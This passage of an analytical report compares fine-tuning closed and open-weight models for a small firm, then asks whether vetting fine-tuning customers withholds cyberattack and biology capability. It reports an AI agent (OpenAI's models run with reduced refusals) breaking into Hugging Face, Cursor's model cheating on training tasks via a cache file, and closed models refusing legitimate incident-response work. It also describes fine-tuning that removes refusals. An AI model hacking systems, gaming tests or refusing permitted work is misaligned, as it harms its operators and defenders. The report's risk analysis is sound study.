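| Untuned GLM-5.3, shared with other customers | $750 |
| Tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI's August 2024 prices | $860 |

OpenAI charged for tuned GPT-4o by the token ($3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), so a customer paid nothing while the model sat idle. Comparing only training prices leaves out this advantage of the closed service. A firm that needs GLM-5.3 available at all hours would pay 35 cents a note, about forty times what tuned GPT-4o cost.

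Billing codes can wait until morning, though. If renting the machines for two hours a night were enough to process the day's notes, the cost would fall to about 3 cents per note. A company selling a live chat service couldn't do this and would probably have to choose the smaller model. Buying the machines makes sense only for heavy, steady use. Eight H200s at $256,000 would pay for themselves in a little over seven months compared with renting them full time, not counting the cost of electricity, the server and someone to maintain it.

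Tinker also lets customers run their tuned models and pay by the token. For GLM-5.3, it charges $3.78 per million input tokens and $12.15 per million output tokens, which would come to about $2,100 a month in this example. But Thinking Machines introduced this option for testing models during training. Its separate service for running models covers only its own Inkling family and has a waiting list for production use, so a small firm should check with the company before building a product on those prices.

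### Staff, safety and liability

If an engineer costs the firm $150,000 a year, a month of preparing records, comparing runs and setting up the server costs $12,500, nearly thirty times the price of the GLM-5.3 training job. Fine-tuning a closed model would also require some of this work, since OpenAI's customers had to clean their own records. The extra work with an open-weight model is mostly running it, and a ten-person firm may have nobody who knows how.

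The firm also has to run its own safety checks on the tuned model, or go without them, whereas Microsoft runs these checks for its customers. Going without them hardly matters for software that only returns billing codes, but it would if patients could type to the model.

The firm is also responsible for security. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, makes this point about both open and closed models in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Guillaume Princen of Anthropic has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert replies that everyone can see their flaws and so can fix them. Both men have a stake in the argument. The firm's own server, which handles patients' notes, is probably a bigger worry than any flaw in the weights.

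If a tuned model assigns the wrong codes and an insurer demands its money back, the firm can't expect much help from its supplier. Thinking Machines disclaims all liability for models that customers tune on Tinker, and makes customers responsible for following the original developer's terms. Closed developers also limit their liability, so the difference in protection between open-weight and closed models is smaller than it looks.

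The terms for the weights can matter more. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including versions that customers have modified. It forbids automated decisions that affect a person's rights, for example in health care or insurance. Assigning a billing code might count if the code decides whether an insurer pays, so the firm would be safer having a person approve each one. The university group should also read the policy closely, because it forbids disabling measures built into the model and doesn't make clear whether that covers an experiment on how refusals break down.

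### When customers won't accept a Chinese model

Every GLM, Kimi and Qwen model in the price table is Chinese. If a hospital or government agency refuses software built on Chinese AI, the billing firm has to start from a non-Chinese model, even if its tuned GLM-5.3 works well.

Governments have already banned some Chinese apps. In January 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred DeepSeek and several others from state devices. The usual worry is that an app sends data to China. That doesn't apply to a firm that runs downloaded weights on American machines, because it sends the Chinese developer nothing, but a customer might still fear hidden flaws in the model or in code it writes. A procurement form may not distinguish between the app and the weights, and a ten-person firm is in no position to argue with a hospital's lawyers, so it should ask its customers whether they would accept a Chinese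 model before training one.

American alternatives to Chinese models are easy to tune. Tinker offers Thinking Machines' Inkling models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together also tunes Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 4. How much performance the firm gives up depends on the task. SemiAnalysis collects the developers' own scores, which are only roughly comparable because the test set-ups differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 56 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scores 88. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron scores 87 and GLM-5.2 scores 91. A company building a software agent would therefore lose a lot by avoiding Chinese models. The billing firm might lose little, because its task is probably more like answering questions.

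### What the firm gains in exchange

Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, control and a stable version of the model among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware. To run Qwen3.8-27B this way, the firm needs a server and one H100, which costs about $25,000 on its own, and no patient's note has to leave the building. The hardware for GLM-5.3 costs a quarter of a million dollars, so a small firm that wants full control will usually have to accept a weaker model.

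A firm that uses a hosted service loses part of the benefit of an open-weight model, because it has to upload its records to another company. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, promises not to train on customers' data but reserves the right to have people or software review it. A hospital that objected to sending notes to OpenAI might well object to sending them to Thinking Machines.

Hosts also retire models faster than OpenAI does. On 12 December 2025 Thinking Machines added two Qwen models that can interpret images. According to its *Model Deprecations*, it retired both six months later, on 12 June 2026, along with more than a dozen others, including Llama 3.3 70B. By contrast, OpenAI has let at least some customers fine-tune GPT-4o for more than two years. Thinking Machines advises customers against depending heavily on any one model.

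A customer of an open-weight service, however, may be able to take the model when it leaves. Tinker's terms let customers download the weights of certain open models and the changes they have made to them. A firm that does this can keep using its model on another host. It needs the original model as well as its changes, which are stored as LoRA matrices and work only with the exact weights they were trained on. The firm should also check that its model qualifies. The terms refer to open models that existed when Thinking Machines last revised them, in January 2026, so they may not cover GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

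### Who is moving to open-weight models, and why

In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, reported by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies said they plan to use more open-weight AI over the next year. This is weak evidence about a firm of ten people, because large companies have engineers to spare. The executives were also describing plans, which they may not carry out, and Capgemini has some interest in news of a coming change because it earns money by helping large companies adopt AI.

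Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European online bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. It also reports that the German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. Revolut's example shows that a bank can be comfortable using Chinese models for internal work, but not that it would be comfortable selling a product built on one.

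In July 2026 the venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared the prices of leading open-weight models with that of GPT-5.2, for a customer who sends nine tokens for every one the model returns. The median open-weight model was about 15% cheaper, and only the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. These prices are for shared, unmodified models, so a firm that needs its own tuned copy could easily pay more than it would for a closed model.

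None of this is evidence that open-weight models have replaced fine-tuning that a developer refused. Revolut and SAP already had the closed models they wanted and switched to save money, and neither is reported to have tuned the replacements. The Capgemini figure would be just as high if OpenAI had never refused anyone. To learn how refused customers fared, researchers would have to survey firms that were refused fine-tuning of a particular closed model about what they use now and how much worse it is. They would also need to include the firms that gave up, which are not counted in any figures for open-weight adoption.

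## Three cases of organisations turning to open-weight models

Without a survey of refused customers, the best evidence comes from individual cases. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when closed ones wouldn't do an urgent job. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, trained an open-weight model to compete with closed ones. On OpenAI's developer forum, some of its fine-tuning customers have discussed the end of the service.

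### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what the attacker had reached, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

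Staff first sent the work, which included real attack commands and exploit code, to closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. She quotes the company's later report, according to which they "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it.

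Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company's systems.

The company didn't say how accurate the analysis was, or how it compared with what Opus and Fable could have done without their safeguards. Fable 5 scores higher on general benchmarks, so it might well have done better if it had answered. But the company only needed a model that would answer and was good enough to read the log, and GLM-5.2 met both requirements.

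Hugging Face's case involved Anthropic's models refusing its requests, rather than a refusal to allow fine-tuning. The company wanted answers from an existing model, and its disclosure doesn't mention training GLM-5.2. The case is still relevant to a security firm that wants to fine-tune a closed model to stop it refusing legitimate work, because the firm may not need to fine-tune if an open-weight model already answers. It is much less relevant to the billing firm, whose problem is wrong answers rather than refusals.

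### Three readings of the refusal

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI also announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted programme for defensive security work. Hugging Face had begun its investigation, using open-weight models, before the two companies' teams made contact.

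After the episode, Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue argued that defenders everywhere, not just a selected few, need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, CNA reported. His company hosts open-weight models, so it would benefit if more people used them. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

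Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. The Hugging Face case supports his point about defenders, since the safeguards hindered one. It is poor evidence that attackers can still get capable models, because the attacking models came from inside OpenAI and ran with weaker safeguards than the public gets.

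Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agreed that the safeguards on American models give their competitors an opening. But he opposed simply removing the safeguards, and said developers should give different users different levels of access.

Kothari's approach would require vetting. A company under attack can't wait for approval, as the timing of Hugging Face's admission to OpenAI's programme shows, so it would need to apply in advance. It might also have to apply to several developers. OpenAI's programme gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models, but the refusals had come from Anthropic's. An open-weight model avoids both problems, provided the company can run it.

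A reader who commented on the disclosure doubted that smaller companies could do this. The reader pointed out that Hugging Face has accelerators to spare, and asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be enough for everyone else. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on "4 sparks", presumably Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers. Four of these have 512 GB of memory in total. GLM-5.2 is about the same size as GLM-5.3, which takes up roughly 750 GB, so it would fit only if compressed to about half a byte per parameter. That could make the model less accurate, and neither reader reported trying it on a real attack. A small company could rent access to the model instead, but it would then be sending stolen credentials to another firm.

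### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor offers its customers closed models from several developers alongside its own model, Composer. When it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reported that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own server and reading the model's name in a request. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through the hosting company Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership.

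*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued its pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and finished this stage with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model worked on software problems in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools that customers' agents have. Cursor updated all the model's weights in this stage too, instead of using LoRA.

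Cursor's training reinforces attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Many versions of this method divide each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but Cursor decided against it. Suppose one attempt out of four solves the problem, so the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The successful attempt is 0.75 above average, or 1.73 standard deviations. Now suppose all four solve it and one is slightly tidier, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.02. The tidier attempt is only 0.015 above average, but this is also 1.73 standard deviations. Dividing would therefore reward a trivial difference in style as strongly as solving the problem. A firm that runs its own reinforcement learning needs someone who can spot such flaws in a training method.

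Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. To test this, Cursor measured Composer's average score and its best score from several attempts at each problem, and both rose during training. If the model had only become more consistent, the best score should have stayed about the same, so the result suggests that Composer also learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

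### How Composer compared with closed models

The table compares Composer 2 with the model it started from and two closed models of the time. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug-fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line. Brackets show the score reported by a model's developer where it differs.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
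|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, training closed 25.3 points of the 27.9-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, and put the model ahead of Opus 4.6. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual was much smaller: 8.6 points if Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 is right, but less than one point if Moonshot's is. Composer improved most on the test that most resembled its training, which is what a customer wants from fine-tuning if the test also resembles the customer's work. But Cursor wrote and ran CursorBench, and it also sells Composer.

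The Terminal-Bench comparison also slightly favours Composer, because OpenAI's safety filters refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks in Cursor's tests and Cursor scored them as zero. A customer who got the same refusals would also find GPT-5.4 less useful for those tasks, but the zero scores don't measure its skill.

Some outside evidence supports Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May and built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The Decoder reported that it matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Cursor's own benchmark and cost less than a dollar per task, while competitors cost up to eleven dollars.

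These results are the strongest public evidence so far that a tuned open-weight model can compete with the best closed models that customers can only prompt. They don't show how much a customer loses by being refused fine-tuning, because Cursor didn't put GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 through the same training and had no public way to do so.

### What Composer required

VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion when Composer 2 came out. A Cursor executive quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, which means Cursor's own training used about three times as much. The Decoder reported that Cursor's share was 85% for Composer 2.5, nearly six times the base model's share.

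Full fine-tuning of a model this size takes about 17 TB of memory, or 208 H100s, by the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter. Cursor may have needed less because it used newer chips and more compact number formats, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* still describes a very large operation. The training job used accelerators in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Cursor ran the model's attempts in their own virtual machines, and each of its clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Its engineers also wrote their own low-level code for the accelerators, while Fireworks ran the copies of the model that generated the attempts.

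Cursor also needed suitable problems. It reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it created 25 times as many synthetic tasks for that model as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the program passes its original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, but a small firm could easily mistake such cheating for progress.

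A ten-person firm therefore can't expect to repeat Cursor's results with a LoRA job that costs a few hundred dollars. Its task may be much easier, and assigning billing codes doesn't require hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. But Composer was made by giving an open-weight model an enormous amount of extra training, so its results don't show a small firm how well such a model would perform after only a little.

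In April 2026, even Cursor said that a lack of computing power was holding back its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). It formed a partnership with SpaceX, and by May the two were training a much larger model from scratch. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. The open-weight model was therefore partly a way for Cursor to build a competitive product before it had the computing power to train its own model from scratch.

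No developer is reported to have refused Cursor fine-tuning before it built Composer. However, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to end all of Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026, but announced a temporary extension that day, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). If the extension ends, Cursor could still offer its own model, but customers who specifically want OpenAI's models would lose access to them through Cursor.

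### What OpenAI's customers say they will do

The customers on OpenAI's developer forum are closer to those refused fine-tuning, because they are losing fine-tuning itself. They are also much less certain what to do. By May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would close the service in stages, nobody in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had said they were moving to an open-weight model. One poster worried that the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another complained that the newer models cost more and left no room for experimenting with machine learning. A third guessed that OpenAI had only paused fine-tuning until it had more computing power.

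Some customers doubted that prompting would be enough. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieval (adding relevant documents to each request) don't produce a consistent personality. Another poster had tuned a model for work in a particular profession, found general models too inaccurate, and asked what to do now. In *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, someone who wanted to use reinforcement fine-tuning on that model asked whether there was an alternative, and a reply said that OpenAI was ending fine-tuning altogether. The opening post in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* said the decision removed much of the appeal of using OpenAI.

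These are anecdotes from a handful of anonymous people who may not represent organisations. Customers who are happy prompting a newer model have little reason to complain, and those who have already moved to open-weight models may no longer read OpenAI's forum. Active customers could also keep training until January 2027, so in May they didn't yet have to choose.

The character designer may be fairly easy to help, because supervised fine-tuning suits style and some small open-weight models already score about as well as GPT-4.1. The designer could train one of these on the same examples. Only the designer could judge, by trying it, whether its characters were as good. The customer who needs professional accuracy faces a harder choice, because a mistake may matter more and the newest closed models may have improved enough to do the job without tuning.

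### Successes and failures that stay private

Hugging Face and Cursor both moved quickly. Hugging Face publicly described its GLM-5.2 analysis three days after the attack ended, and Cursor released Composer 2.5 about two months after Composer 2. Both companies had access to plenty of accelerators and to engineers who work with language models every day. The forum posters may have had neither, and some were still asking what their options were.

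Firms that try an open-weight model and fail have little reason to announce it, so a few public successes are weak evidence of how many firms refused fine-tuning find a good substitute.

Counting public cases could also make substitution look rarer than it is, because some successes stay private. Any firm whose customers distrust Chinese AI has a reason not to name its base model. Composer 2 might have passed for a model that Cursor had trained from scratch if Fynn had not been curious.

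Companies that host fine-tuning, such as Thinking Machines and Together AI, could probably give a better estimate, because they can see how many customers train a model and then stop using it. They would have to ask those customers whether a closed-model developer had first refused to let them fine-tune its model.

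## Whether open-weight models already give attackers what vetting withholds

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of both open-weight and closed models. So vetting keeps something from an attacker only if the closed model would be more useful than the open-weight one once both had stopped refusing. Developers of open-weight models have usually tested only the version they release, which doesn't show how useful the model would be once it stopped refusing. In 2025 OpenAI tested more than the released version of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

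### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They simulated an attacker with expert staff, specialised training data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, so few real attackers could have done better.

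Part of the training taught the model to stop refusing requests, and afterwards it refused almost none and kept its general ability. The rest produced two specialised versions. The biology version was trained to answer difficult questions using a web browser. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

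Wallace and colleagues compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High" risk in both fields. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the tuned gpt-oss couldn't beat o3, it was probably below High too. For biology, they also tested three open-weight competitors, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

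The training helped a lot in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. On OpenAI's four tests, the model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

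In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The tuned model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system would probably be noticed first.

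These results gave OpenAI two reasons to think release was acceptable. The tuned model was no more dangerous overall than o3, which was below High, and other open-weight models were already at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not substantially advance them, and OpenAI took this into account when it released the model. The researchers hadn't trained the competing models the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But better data and tools might have made the tuned gpt-oss more capable.

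We can't learn much about today's models from these results. Kimi K3 scores about ten points higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

### How far open-weight models trail at cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open-weight and closed models the same cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

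The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

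AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the same network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. They also used ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits (working attacks). The leading closed models achieved the most serious outcome, letting the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

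Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to the company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it is as good as the best closed models at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks that each require many dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports the results. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports the closed models' scores on Irregular's tests, which come from separate evaluations.

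| Task | Tester | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench score) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Developing attacks within six hours (ExploitGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
| Complete exploits in 410 attempts (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
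| Many-step attacks (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 |
| Simulated corporate network | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

Anthropic's comparison is the most striking because, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the company had withheld Mythos Preview from the public over cybersecurity concerns. AISI had described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and wouldn't predict whether open-weight models could repeat those jumps. By August, an open-weight model had nearly matched one of the two models on a single test. But Mythos 5 is further ahead, and Irregular's results suggest that open-weight models are still much worse at carrying out an attack from beginning to end.

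Epoch AI combined several cyber tests in October and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI used different tests for its July estimate, so the two results don't show that the gap has grown.

Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may come from memory. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, though in some of those runs the code only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory, so tests on open-source code may exaggerate how well both kinds of model find flaws in software that was not in their training data.

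### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models covers hacking and furniture assembly but not biology.

The gpt-oss study shows roughly how open-weight and closed models compared in 2025. On SecureBio's tests, the tuned gpt-oss matched o3, a closed model about four months older. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Vetting customers who wanted to tune the model behind ChatGPT Agent could therefore have denied attackers something that gpt-oss didn't offer. It is unclear whether the same is true of today's best open-weight models.

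Even a current comparison wouldn't show how much a model with a good score helps someone make a weapon, which is the more important uncertainty. For one of OpenAI's tests, scientists wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, introduced a mistake, and asked the model what had gone wrong. This comes closer to testing practical knowledge than a textbook question does, but the model only has to write an answer, while an attacker also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A controlled trial comparing novices with and without the model would be better evidence, though it would be slow and hard to run for every new release.

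Tests that find no danger are also hard to trust. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scores about as well overall as the best closed model of March 2026. If Anthropic couldn't rule out serious help from its own model after extensive testing, nobody can confidently rule it out for an open-weight model of similar ability. This uncertainty weakens any claim that vetting is useless in biology or that it contains the danger.

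### Where vetting achieves nothing

The argument that vetting is futile is strongest for older closed models. Kimi K3 is far ahead of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were among the last models that OpenAI let the public tune. An attacker refused either of them could probably do better by downloading Kimi K3 for free. GLM-5.3 may be as good as any closed model at finding known flaws in software, so vetting would withhold little in that area even if a developer offered tuning of its newest model.

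Cost is no obstacle either. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals are not much of an obstacle, since GLM-5.3 attempted every attack in Irregular's test.

Attackers know about these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that members of Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 for hacking. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The forum posts show interest but no damage. The Taiwan case is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the attackers wanted a closed model or that a closed model would have helped them less.

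*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, partly defends open release. It argues that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because running and tuning them takes expertise and a lot of hardware. However, commercial hosts now tune GLM-5.3 for a few hundred dollars, and their published terms mention little checking beforehand. These hosts can at least monitor customers and close their accounts, but nobody can do that to someone who runs a smaller model privately, and smaller models are improving. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

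### What only the newest closed models can do

Vetting still withholds something useful from attackers where closed models are clearly ahead. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. At these rates, an attacker would need about 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90% chance of at least one success, but only two or three with those closed models. Failed attempts in the simulation only use up computing time, because AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice the attack. The closed models' advantage may therefore matter more to an attacker in practice than in the test.

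This argument applies to any dangerous skill the model has, whether or not fine-tuning adds to it. The cyber training in the gpt-oss study hardly improved the model. If the newest closed models respond similarly, a malicious customer would gain mainly by weakening the models' refusals, which would expose skills the models already have. This may not hold for every kind of attack, because Makora's success with GPU kernels shows that training can greatly improve a model in some specialised fields.

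If the skill is already in the model, though, vetting only the fine-tuning customers isn't enough, because an attacker who can get the same help by prompting has no need to apply for fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vetting for fine-tuning makes sense as an extension of such checks. Without them, it could be expensive and still not stop attackers who use prompting.

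The advantage also doesn't last. In July, Kimi K3 produced no exploits of the most serious kind on ExploitBench, but in August GLM-5.3 was nearly level with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's version of the test. A developer that justifies vetting by a particular skill has to check regularly that open-weight models still lack it. At present the argument mainly supports vetting for private fine-tuning programmes and any future service built on the newest models, since the models that the public can tune are well behind those.

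### Months for defenders to prepare

Even a temporary advantage may be worth protecting. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. If a company fixes a flaw in the third month, an attacker can't exploit it with an open-weight model that becomes capable of doing so in the sixth. So a few months of vetting could prevent some harm permanently. The benefit formula doesn't count this because it considers one attacker at one time.

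jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a blog post prompted by GLM-5.3-Flash, calls for the industry to use frontier models to find and fix as many flaws as possible in the time left. The difficult part, in jyn's view, is getting the fixes installed. Open-weight models can help with the search too. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

Firefox shows how little time defenders can have to prepare. Its developers publish a fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw while those users are still vulnerable. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released only four months after Mythos Preview, had done something similar for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000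 each. A browser maker could use those four months to speed up its updates, but many organisations can't change that quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point may hold for a browser that updates itself, but it's less true of a hospital with old equipment.

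The preparation time is also shrinking. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half. Defenders benefit from that time only if they can get access to the closed models, which Hugging Face found difficult during its own emergency, so vetting that keeps out defenders along with attackers wastes much of it.

A six-month lag on a benchmark helps defenders plan by estimating when a capability will be available to download, but it doesn't predict when attacks will increase or by how much. Harm could begin before open-weight models catch up on the benchmark. UK AISI and CAISI measured the leading American models with their safeguards switched off, but an attacker without special access has to deal with those safeguards and may get more use from a lower-scoring open-weight model that attempts everything. Harm could also begin much later, because attackers need time to learn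 new tools and defenders of real networks respond.

### A rule that relaxes as open-weight models improve

A developer could vet customers only for dangerous capabilities that no open-weight model has, and stop when one catches up. Such a rule might work like this:

1. The developer lists the capabilities it is worried about, such as building exploits or helping with work on dangerous pathogens.
2. An evaluator tests the closed model on each of them after removing its refusals, and does the same with the best open-weight models.
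3. If the closed model is clearly ahead on any listed capability, everyone who wants to tune it has to go through vetting.
4. The evaluator repeats the comparison whenever a strong new open-weight model comes out, and the developer drops the vetting once no clear lead remains.

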